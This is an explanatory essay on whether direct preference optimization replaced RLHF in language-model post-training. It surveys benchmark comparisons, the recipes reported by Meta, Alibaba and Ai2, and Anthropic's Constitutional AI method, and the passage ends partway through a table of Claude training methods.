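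In January 2024 Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, devoted the opening letter of its newsletter issue *AI Discovers New Antibiotics, OpenAI Revamps Safety, Researchers Define AGI* to the DPO paper. Ng wrote of RLHF that the Stanford researchers "seem to have replaced it with something simpler and more elegant". Ng also warned that it is easy to get excited about research before it has stood the test of time, and was "cautiously optimistic" about DPO's effect over the next few years. As evidence of adoption, Ng cited one model, Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

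Mixtral was a fair example of a capable model trained with DPO. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) states that Mistral trained the chat version with SFT and then DPO. On December 22, 2023, it was the highest-ranked model with downloadable weights on a public leaderboard based on users' votes, just ahead of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But five models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked above it, and Mixtral's training was not evidence of how those companies had trained their models.

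Ng's letter also went a little beyond the paper. He wrote that DPO achieves RLHF's objective better than "most implementations of RLHF itself", but Rafailov and colleagues had compared it with only a few implementations of PPO on small models. He didn't mention the models' sizes or the makeshift comparison on dialogue.

Later retellings left out more. De Gregorio (2024) gave *DPO, Open-Source's New Weapon in the AI War* the subtitle "The end of RLHF?" and opened with Ng's remark about wanting to give DPO's authors a standing ovation, but without his caution. The opening presents DPO as a breakthrough that could let open-source developers challenge the big technology companies, so a claim about saving effort became a claim about who can compete.

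Singh's (2024) tutorial *What is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)?* introduces DPO as "surpassing traditional RLHF approaches in various tasks". It later repeats the DPO paper's more careful wording, that DPO matches or improves on existing methods in summarization and dialogue, but omits the model sizes. It also says that RLHF can be less efficient and stable than DPO "especially in large-scale implementations", the case that the DPO paper had left for future work.

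Even a careful author could write as if DPO had already replaced RLHF. The ICLR Blogposts article's summary refers to the "recent displacement" of reinforcement learning by DPO, but the article calls the original experiments "not very convincing" because they were so small. It concludes that removing reinforcement learning from RLHF is a good step for now. Its firm verdict that RLHF is not really online reinforcement learning depends on whether DPO can be made to help in most language model training.

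Some teaching material makes the claim without such reservations. *Reinforcement Learning*, a page of the DAIR.AI Academy, credits DPO with "industry-wide adoption" and says it became "the default alignment method throughout 2024". Its examples are Zephyr, Tülu and Llama 3, which all have downloadable weights, so the page generalizes from the part of the industry that publishes its models to the whole industry. *Ch 7 — DPO, ORPO & Modern Alignment*, from an online course, has "the shift away from RLHF" in its subtitle.

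Other courses avoid the mistake. In *The Post-Training Frontier*, a Stanford lecture, Archit Sharma teaches RLHF and DPO side by side. He co-wrote the DPO paper, yet his slides describe RLHF as "very effective when tuned well" and list as a weakness of DPO that it "does not leverage online data", meaning answers that the model generates during training. They credit DPO with improving open-source models. OpenTrain AI, a vendor, also corrects the claim, beginning *Direct Preference Optimization vs PPO after RLHF* by saying that DPO "did not replace RLHF in full".

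### Four meanings of "replaced"

These sources often disagree because they use "replaced" to mean different things. It can mean that open-source projects switched from RLHF to DPO, that DPO became the algorithm used within preference training, that the leading labs switched, or that DPO produces better models. People easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another.

For open-source projects, the claim is largely right for late 2023 through 2024. GenAI Systems Lab's *DPO* limits the claim to these projects, saying that DPO replaced PPO "in most open-source fine-tuning pipelines". DPO was practical to adopt because its loss takes a few lines of code, common training libraries soon included it, and DPO needs neither a reward model nor a value network. Oakland University's *RLHF vs DPO Pipeline*, a classroom demonstration, counts four models in memory for PPO and two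 for DPO. "Replaced" is still slightly misleading, because many projects had no working PPO stage for DPO to replace. Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open models that their developers called "aligned" had gone through SFT alone.

In preference training, DPO can replace the reward model and PPO while the rest of the recipe stays the same. In his lecture, Lambert calls it "one of the interchangeable optimizers" in a process with many rounds of feedback. People or AI models must still compare answers, and the quality of their comparisons limits the result. OpenTrain AI writes that DPO "simplifies optimization much more than it simplifies measurement". The company supplies people to do such measurement, so the point suits its business, but it also follows from DPO's loss, in which the preference pairs are the only source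 of information about what people want. In this sense, DPO replaced one way of carrying out RLHF, while RLHF in the broad sense continued.

Early retellings offered almost no evidence about the leading labs. The one relevant remark in Interconnects suggested the opposite, that leading labs "clearly" trained reward models separately, "based on many conversations". That is hearsay, though from someone well placed to hear it. Statements that the leading labs had stayed with PPO were often no better supported. Xu, Fu and colleagues wrote in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that PPO had produced both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT supports the claim about ChatGPT, since it referred to InstructGPT's methods. For Claude, the paper's reference is a link to the chat product. Oakland's demonstration lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users of RLHF, and Meta and open-source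 projects as users of DPO, without a source for either.

Whether DPO is the better method is a question for experiments, and two groups published large ones in the first half of 2024.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, set out to explain why DPO led on academic benchmarks if the most successful products used PPO. They began with a theoretical weakness in DPO. In their example, a model can give three answers, and the only comparison in the data ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer has a probability of zero, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided. A model can therefore minimize the loss while giving the unrated third answer 90% of the time. The reference model in the example never gives the third answer, so the KL penalty keeps PPO from giving it.

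The example is extreme, since a real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability. But DPO had a milder form of the same problem in a simulation of eight prompts with eight possible answers each, where it raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

They then compared the methods, along with iterative DPO, on dialogue and programming. In iterative DPO, the current model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The dialogue results below are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming results are for Code Llama with 34 billion.

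| Test | SFT only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Dialogue, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In direct comparisons of the dialogue answers, GPT-4 preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. DPO's safety results were very sensitive to its training data. At first, only 55.4% of its answers were safe. More SFT on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. The DPO model remained much less helpful than the PPO model.

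The abstract's claim that PPO surpasses other methods "in all cases" is too strong. Iterative DPO gave slightly more safe answers than PPO. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, plain SFT solved more programming problems than PPO at all three difficulty levels, for instance 30.0% against 29.4% of the introductory ones.

DPO's score of zero on the competition problems also needs careful interpretation, because the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code, which means its training run broke down. The comparison was uneven too. The DPO model learned from correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while the PPO model generated its own programs and was rewarded when they passed the tests. PPO's training was closer to RLVR than to learning from human preferences, and it gave the PPO model information that the DPO model did not have.

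That difference matters for an argument for DPO in an ICLR Blogposts article. According to the article, the answers that PPO samples add no really new information, because the model writes them and a reward model fitted to the old preferences scores them. Supervised learning on those preferences should therefore work equally well. The argument is somewhat persuasive for dialogue, where no new human judgments enter during training, but it fails for programming because running a new program against tests provides new information.

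Xu and colleagues also showed how easily PPO can perform poorly. With a small batch size, their basic version solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half of what SFT achieved. This rose to 44.4% when they rescaled the rewards, used much larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the model being trained. A group that tried only the basic version could reasonably have concluded that PPO makes models worse.

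A second experiment, reported in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), kept the data more equal. It trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with both methods on five preference datasets. Both methods received the same labeled pairs, at most 60,908 per dataset, though PPO again generated extra answers. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's on every dataset, but by an average of only 0.7 points. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematical problems, which may explain part of the gain.

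The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. When the same model was trained with DPO on each of 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. SFT alone had scored 56.8, so some preference data made the model worse. On the best dataset, UltraFeedback, switching from DPO to PPO raised the average from 61.0 to 62.2, and using a larger reward model raised it to 62.8, mostly by improving arithmetic. A project with limited staff and hardware could sensibly choose DPO, accept the slightly lower score and look for better preference data.

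The paper also misstates one of its own results. It describes an additional experiment on Llama 3 as following the earlier trends, with "DPO performing better than PPO". PPO did better both in the earlier trends and on Llama 3, where it scored 64.9 or 65.8, depending on the reward model, and DPO scored 64.1. Slips like this feed folk narratives, because anyone who quotes the sentence without checking the numbers will report the opposite of the result.

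Both experiments are now dated. They used models of at most 34 billion parameters from the Llama 2 generation, apart from the additional runs on Llama 3, and neither included a modern reasoning model. But they rule out the general claim that DPO won because it was better. In careful tests, PPO usually performed better than DPO, by a wide margin in programming and a small one elsewhere.

### DPO and online methods since then

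Later work has focused less on which algorithm is used and more on where its training answers come from. Online methods train on answers the current model has just generated, while standard DPO is offline and uses a fixed collection. OpenTrain AI summarizes two studies that favor online data. Song and colleagues argue that offline methods need comparisons that cover nearly the full range of possible answers, while online reinforcement learning can succeed with less coverage. Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling from the current model can outperform purely offline training.

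This advantage comes from fresh answers, and PPO is only one way to get them. Lambert's book describes online versions of DPO that sample from the current model, and one of them uses a reward model to label the new pairs. Such a method loses some of the simplicity that made DPO popular.

Online methods do not automatically win either. In tests for RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, PPO reached 59.8 with a reward model that matched the model in training, but only 54.5 with a mismatched one that had scored higher on the benchmark, according to OpenTrain AI. The data for offline DPO have also changed. Around the release of Tülu 3 in late 2024, the usual advice was to take some of the compared answers from the model in training. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were later trained successfully with preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion.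 The theory behind this, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which models wrote the answers.

In a lecture looking back on recipes from late 2025, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He puts the ceiling of offline methods only slightly below that of online methods, and repeats that the base model and the data matter far more than the algorithm. He also says most labs have the engineering resources for other methods with higher peak performance, but his slides list this under "Hypotheses for DPO's role today" and cite no lab for it.

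## What developers reported about using DPO

Lambert cites no lab in the hypotheses about DPO's role, but several developers have described their own methods. In documents published between January 2024 and December 2025, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Ai2 reported using DPO, nearly always with a reward model, reinforcement learning or both. DPO therefore spread well beyond small open projects, but mostly as one part of a larger process.

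The dates in the table are those of the documents, which sometimes appeared weeks after the model.

| Model | Date | Stages | DPO | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | July 2023 | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO | No | Stated by Meta |
| Mixtral Instruct | January 2024 | SFT, DPO | Yes | Stated by Mistral |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | April 2024 | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO, DPO | Yes | Stated by Meta |
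| Qwen2 | July 2024 | SFT, offline DPO, online DPO | Yes | Stated by Alibaba |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | SFT, rejection sampling, DPO | Yes | Stated by Meta |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Yes | Stated by Ai2 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | SFT, online reinforcement learning, DPO | Yes | Stated by Meta |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | December 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Yes | Stated by Ai2 |
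| DeepSeek-R1, MiMo Flash V2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 | 2025–2026 | SFT and reinforcement learning, in some cases with distillation | None listed | Outsiders' summary of the developers' reports |

Mistral is the only developer in the table that reported DPO without describing a reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. *Mixtral of Experts* describes post-training very briefly. It states that Mistral ran DPO on "a paired feedback dataset", but not how large the dataset was or whether people or AI models made the comparisons.

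### Llama 2 and Qwen2

Meta published the Llama 2 paper in July 2023, before DPO had caught on, but its recipe already differed from InstructGPT's. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model on human preferences. Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth version, then applied PPO on top. It ran rejection sampling only on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on that model's answers, a form of distillation.

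Meta also trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During PPO, it used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for answers with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. PPO was a late addition to a process built around reward models and rejection sampling. When Meta left PPO out of its post-training a year later, it kept rejection sampling, which had produced most versions of Llama 2 Chat.

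Alibaba used DPO together with a reward model to train Qwen2, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). It first fine-tuned the model on more than 500,000 examples, then ran DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the next, online stage, the current model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on that pair. This stage needed a separate reward model, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

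Alibaba described both DPO stages under the heading "Reinforcement learning from human feedback", so it treated DPO as a way of doing RLHF in the broad sense.

### Two accounts of Llama 3

Llama 3 is the best-documented case supporting the claim that DPO replaced RLHF. Meta had the staff and computing power to run PPO on large models, tried both PPO and DPO, and explained why it chose DPO. But Meta described the training of "Llama 3" twice and listed different methods each time.

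On April 18, 2024, Meta released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the launch post (Meta, 2024), it described their post-training as a combination of SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO, and credited PPO and DPO with greatly improving reasoning and coding. According to Meta, a model sometimes produces the right reasoning for a hard question but has not learned to select it, and training on preference rankings teaches it to do so. By this account, PPO contributed to the finished models.

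Other sites repeated the list. Hugging Face, which hosts models and worked with Meta on the release, named all four methods in *Welcome Llama 3* but spelled out DPO as "direct policy optimization". Interconnects' *Llama 3* called the recipe a "wild alignment workflow" and pointed out that DPO was the only method Meta had added since Llama 2. It also attributed "most improvements" to cleaning the data, whereas Meta had written only that "some of our biggest improvements" came from curating the data and checking its quality.

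In July, Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which lists SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, and mentions PPO only as an algorithm Meta had explored. This seems to contradict the April post, probably because the two describe different models. According to a note in the paper, all its results are for Llama 3.1, which Meta calls "Llama 3" for brevity. The account of post-training applies to the 405-billion-parameter model unless Meta notes otherwise, and Meta was still training its largest models when it wrote the April post. The simplest reading is that Meta used PPO for the April models and dropped it for Llama 3.1.

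Neither document confirms this. The July paper lists the April models as part of the Llama 3 family but gives no separate recipe for them and no reason why its methods differ from those in the launch post. The April post may instead have listed every method Meta tried during development. That is less likely because Meta wrote in the post that PPO improved the models, though a launch post is weak evidence. The documents show only that Meta reported both PPO and DPO for Llama 3, and DPO without PPO for Llama 3.1.

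Retellings usually drop the version number. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models for readers in other academic disciplines, treats everything from Llama 3 to Llama 3.3 as one family. It contrasts Llama 3, which "adopts" DPO, with other families "that employ RLHF", and repeats Meta's finding that DPO needed less computing than PPO and performed better. The contrast with RLHF does not come from Meta, which described its post-training as aligning the model with human feedback. The survey's passage on Llama 3 also omits the reward model. A reader would conclude that Meta had left RLHF behind, although Alibaba's report from the same month as Meta's paper classes DPO as RLHF.

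### Why Meta preferred DPO

Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that DPO required less computing for large models and performed better than PPO, especially on tests like IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. Meta was also concerned about the stability and scaling of more complex algorithms.

Meta's experience with Llama 2 helps explain the concern about scale. Each PPO iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, and Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations, or about 18 to 37 hours in total. That is not long, but PPO has to generate new answers throughout training, and the way Meta split the model across many GPUs initially made generation about 20 times slower. The engineers reduced the slowdown by gathering the model's weights on each machine before generation started. Such problems would have been harder to solve for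 a model with 405 billion parameters, which is almost six times as large.

Meta's claim that DPO performed better is harder to assess because Meta gave no scores or settings for its PPO runs alongside it. Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues had found the opposite in comparisons published that year, though on much smaller models. Meta may have tuned DPO more thoroughly, or DPO may have suited its models and data better. Meta's statement is good evidence of why it chose DPO, but weaker evidence that DPO is the better algorithm.

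Meta also brought DPO closer to online training by mainly using the newest preference data, which annotators had produced by comparing answers from the best models of earlier rounds. These answers therefore resembled those the model in training would write, which reduced the main weakness of offline DPO.

Meta also excluded special tokens, such as those that mark where an answer ends, from the DPO loss. Both answers in a pair contain the same special tokens, so DPO trains the model to make them more probable in the preferred answer and less probable in the rejected one. Meta suspected that this conflict was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

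The other change addressed DPO's tendency to make even preferred answers less probable. Meta added a term that rewards the model directly for giving the preferred answer $y_w$ a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

In the example of the two moon landing explanations, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave the same DPO loss as −1 and −6, because the margin was 5 in both cases. With the new term, the total loss is 0.6 higher in the second case, because the logarithm of the simple explanation's probability is 3 lower. This assumes that Meta summed the term over all tokens without averaging. The new term makes it harder for the model to reduce its loss by making both explanations improbable.

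### The reward model in Llama 3.1

Meta called a reward model and a language model the "backbone" of its post-training strategy. It ran six rounds of training, and the reward model's role is easiest to see by looking at just one.

Each round began with new human comparisons. For a prompt such as the one about the moon landing, an annotator saw two answers from different models, picked the better one, and rated how much better it was on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The annotator could then edit the winner to improve it. Meta discarded pairs in which the answers were too similar, and trained the reward model on all the remaining comparisons it had collected so far.

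The latest chat model then typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best. Meta combined these answers with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the mixture. It then trained the resulting model with DPO on the newest comparisons. Finally, Meta averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. The improved models helped produce the data for the next round.

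The reward model was therefore involved in training before DPO began. Meta also selected high-quality examples by keeping those with reward scores in the top quarter or high ratings from a Llama model. For mathematics, it trained reward models to score either the final result or the individual steps of a solution, and used them to remove faulty reasoning from the training data.

Meta used programs for some of the filtering. For about a million synthetic coding dialogues, Llama 3 wrote solutions and tests, and Meta ran the tests and asked the model to revise any solution that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Only dialogues that passed every check went into SFT. RLVR also gets its rewards from programs that check answers, but here Meta used the programs to select examples for fine-tuning, without a reinforcement learning algorithm.

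Meta's documented change was replacing PPO with DPO. It kept human comparisons, a reward model and repeated sampling. So even in the strongest example of DPO replacing RLHF, DPO replaced only one algorithm within preference training.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Ai2's recipes let readers see what DPO contributed. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the 405-billion-parameter version after each of the three training stages. The preference pairs for DPO came partly from comparing the model's own answers after SFT with the outputs of other models.

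| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO raised the average by about twice as much as RLVR did. DPO's largest effect by far was on open-ended answers, where no program can check the result. It lowered the score in competition mathematics, but RLVR more than made up for the loss. This suggests that the two methods complemented each other in Tülu 3. The table has no run that used PPO with a reward model in place of DPO, so it does not show what that would have achieved.

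Ai2 soon applied the recipe to its own base models. Lambert later said of Olmo 2 that "we just applied the recipe", but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Olmo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than Tülu 3. Two models can go through the same stages and still need separate experiments to find settings that work.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the same order of stages in *Olmo 3*, after reasoning models had become common. They used it for both Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the final evaluation.

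Ai2 chose its DPO pairs according to the theory of delta learning. Slides by Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, illustrate why this seemed promising. A student model solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 46.4% after fine-tuning on weak models' answers, but 81.5% after DPO on pairs of weak answers. Fine-tuning teaches the student to imitate weak answers, while DPO teaches it how a weak answer differs from an even weaker one, and that difference can point toward answers better than both. Ettinger and colleagues write that the preference stage improved Think's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

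In late 2025, a recipe that included DPO could still produce a reasoning model competitive with other open models of its size. The later Olmo 3.1 Think, for which Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning stage, scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Qwen 3 scored higher on a programming test, 90.2 to 83.3.

### The decline after early 2025

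By then, few leading open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download, reported using DPO. The fullest discussion of the change is Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation between Lambert and Timbers, who had worked together on Olmo 3 at Ai2. Timbers said that DPO "starts to disappear" from the leading recipes with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025 that made large-scale reinforcement learning the center of post-training. Olmo 3 still used DPO, but "basically everyone else" had dropped it. According to Timbers, the other developers now incorporate preferences through the reward during reinforcement learning, for example with a reward model.

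The written summary of the conversation broadly supports this. It covers models that DeepSeek, Xiaomi, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Moonshot AI and Z.ai released from January 2025 onward, and lists DPO for none of them. In 2026, several of these developers trained specialist models, then distilled them into one general model.

The summary is not strong evidence about any single model, however. It covers each recipe in only a few words, so it could leave out a minor DPO stage. Lambert describes it as notes from a slide deck "created with AI assistance", and at least one entry is wrong. For Llama 2, it lists rejection sampling followed by PPO in each round, but Meta did not add PPO until late in the process.

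The summary also leaves out Llama 4, which does not fit a clean break in January 2025. In its announcement that April, Meta described a light SFT stage, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage. Meta was therefore still using DPO three months after R1, but as a final adjustment, with reinforcement learning as the main stage. The summary's entry for DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, already consists of SFT and reinforcement learning with GRPO. Part of the apparent decline may therefore be a change in which developers outsiders see as leaders. If they look to Meta one year and DeepSeek the next, DPO seems to disappear even if neither company has changed its methods.

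NVIDIA is a better candidate for a company that actually moved away from DPO. Lambert recalled that it had used DPO for its smaller Nemotron models and guessed that it had not for the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, but said he had not fully confirmed this before the conversation.

Lambert calls his explanation for the decline a "hypothesis". Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 largely on answers from other developers' models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek. These answers differ a lot from what the Olmo base model would write, so SFT leaves minor flaws that DPO helps to fix. A developer with a more refined process trains on answers closer to its own model's, which leaves fewer flaws for DPO to fix. Lambert still expects DPO to work well for teams that are building a recipe from scratch and want cheap improvements.

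The hypothesis is plausible, but Llama 3.1 doesn't fit it well. Meta fine-tuned that model largely on answers from its own earlier versions and still found DPO useful. Meta's recipe had no reinforcement learning stage. Developers may have dropped DPO mainly because reinforcement learning took over the same work, and the origin of the SFT data may matter less. A test would need to add and remove the DPO stage in recipes with different kinds of SFT data, with and without reinforcement learning afterward.

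Timbers was less sure that the change had a technical reason. He noted that NVIDIA had seen large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in another model, Nemotron 3 Super, although such stages had also gone out of fashion. He suspected that some changes in recipes follow fashion more than rigorous comparisons. Lambert likewise joked that people who use DPO "will be looked down upon". If they are right, the absence of DPO from recent reports is weak evidence that it would not have helped.

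Both men also warned against treating Olmo 3 as a guide to the leading labs. Lambert called its simple recipe "not representative of what all the frontier labs are doing". He thought the three stages of Tülu 3 were simpler than what labs did in 2024 but produced a similar outcome, and that the two approaches diverged afterward. He explained that a recipe with many specialist models needs many teams working in parallel, and Olmo 3 was already straining Ai2's capacity. Ai2 added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding its process around reinforcement learning. Lambert thought this was easier but left less room for improvement, though he was not sure that a recipe like DeepSeek's would have been useful for models as small as Olmo 3.

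Lambert and Timbers describe Ai2's limits from direct experience, but their view of the frontier labs comes from a well-informed reading of other companies' reports. The decline of DPO is therefore an inference by outsiders, with good support for developers that publish their recipes and very little for those that do not.

### What is known about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published too little to show whether they use DPO in their main models. The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 don't settle the question. Detail was also lacking in November 2024, when Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had public post-training data.

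Summaries of the field sometimes fill this gap with confident claims. In slides prepared for their conversation in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), Lambert and Timbers write that in 2024 "closed recipes use many stages of RLHF". They may well be right, since both know people in the industry, but they name no company and cite no document for this claim, so a reader cannot check it. It is also unclear whether "RLHF" here includes DPO.

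A company's customer products are also weak evidence of how it trains its own models. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering "preference fine-tuning", a service that uses DPO to adapt its models to a customer's own pairs of answers. DPO suits this service because the customer only has to supply a file of comparisons, and OpenAI does not have to train a reward model for each customer. These reasons do not apply to OpenAI's own models, for which it has the resources to train reward models and run long reinforcement learning. The service shows that OpenAI can run DPO on its models, but not that it used DPO to make them.

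Adoption figures have a similar problem. A claim such as "65% of YC startups use DPO", about companies backed by the investor Y Combinator, comes with no source, date or definition of "use". The percentage could refer to startups that have trained a model with DPO, or to those that use a model Meta trained with it, such as Llama 3.1. Even an accurate count of startups would not show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models.

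## The belief that Claude is trained by AI feedback instead of human feedback

Many explainers confidently say that OpenAI trains its models on human judgments, while Anthropic has replaced those judgments with a written constitution and feedback from an AI model. They are partly right, since Anthropic does train Claude with AI feedback and published the method that popularized this approach. But people supplied many of the judgments in that method, and Anthropic still listed human feedback among Claude's training methods in February 2026.

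The belief appears most plainly in teaching material. GenAI Systems Lab's *Constitutional AI* claims that Anthropic's method "replaces human preference labellers with a self-critique process", and calls the 2022 paper on it "the paper behind how Claude is trained". KubeDojo's *Advanced Generation Techniques*, a course module, promises to teach AI feedback "instead of human feedback" and how Claude "was trained differently from ChatGPT". A diagram from another course, Brain Drip, calls ranking by human annotators the "OpenAI approach".

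Other writers leave room for human feedback, but only through words like "mainly" and "purely", which a hurried reader may miss. In January 2026, AI News Hub's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness* (2026) described Claude as following written guidelines "instead of relying mainly on human feedback". In May, TDWI (2026) wrote that principles guide Claude "rather than purely" inferred human preferences.

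Anthropic's own publicity invited the contrast between AI and human feedback. In a policy memo, Anthropic described RLHF, with its human crowdworkers, as the "current industry standard" and presented Constitutional AI as a new approach. The abstract of the original paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), contains an even more quotable line: "The only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". That sentence is about training a model to be harmless, but when quoted alone it seems to cover all of the model's training. Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI*, an early popular explainer, summed up the idea with the question "what if the AI gives feedback to itself?"

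### The method of the 2022 paper

The procedure starts with a model that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF, using only human judgments of helpfulness. Such a model tends to comply with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app.

**Critique and revision.** The researchers ask the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking the neighbor's wifi would invade their privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the plan. The model goes through this four times for each prompt, guided each time by one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The researchers used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest.

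The researchers use supervised learning to fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers. To keep it useful, they also train it on the original helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people.

The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one with no post-training, receives a principle and the two answers, labeled A and B. Under one principle, it judges which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers rescale the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" so that they add up to 1.

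Anthropic trained a preference model, also called a reward model, on a mix of these AI comparisons and human comparisons. Reinforcement learning against the model's scores then worked the same way as in RLHF. Anthropic called this stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

An AI comparison carries more information than a person's choice of a winner, because it includes a degree of confidence. If $p$ is the rescaled probability of option A, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the preference model's scores, the usual loss for such a label is

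$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is lowest when the score difference $r_A - r_B$ equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is a lead of about 1.1 points for A when $p$ is 0.75. A label of exactly 1 would push the scores apart without limit, and Bai and colleagues found that labels of 0 or 1 gave much worse results. The problem returned when they let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, because its probabilities were then almost always close to 0 or 1. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the ideal lead at about 0.4 points.

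### Which judgments came from people

The preference model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness. People made about 43% of these comparisons, as well as the earlier ones used to train the initial helpful model. Bai and colleagues wrote that their method "partially replaces" RLHF and described the preference model as a human/AI hybrid.

Even this division of labor was a choice made for the experiment. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues explained that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but left out human labels for harmlessness because they wanted to demonstrate the technique. The paper is therefore weak evidence for the proportions of human and AI feedback used to train any commercial Claude model.

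GenAI Systems Lab also wrongly credits self-critique with replacing human preference labels. Self-critique produces examples for fine-tuning, and the AI comparisons replace the labels. The critiques made little difference for the largest models, which produced answers about as harmless when asked to revise without critiquing first.

The results gave Anthropic good reason to use AI feedback. Crowdworkers compared 52-billion-parameter models in conversation and found those trained with AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison was uneven, because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The workers who supplied the older harm labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasive answers. Human labels collected under the new instructions might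 have closed some of the gap. Too much training with AI feedback also led the model to add lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

### What Anthropic stated about each Claude model

In March 2024, Anthropic's model card *The Claude 3 Model Family* listed both kinds of feedback in Claude 3's training: "human feedback techniques" and Constitutional AI, which Anthropic said it had also used for earlier Claude models. The card also listed "selecting preferred model outputs" among data workers' tasks. Most of that work went into safety research, and Anthropic used some of it to train its models.

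Anthropic (2026) summarizes the system cards for later models on its Transparency Hub website. The table shows which methods the Claude 3 card and these summaries name.

| Model | Release | Human feedback | AI feedback or Constitutional AI | Character traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
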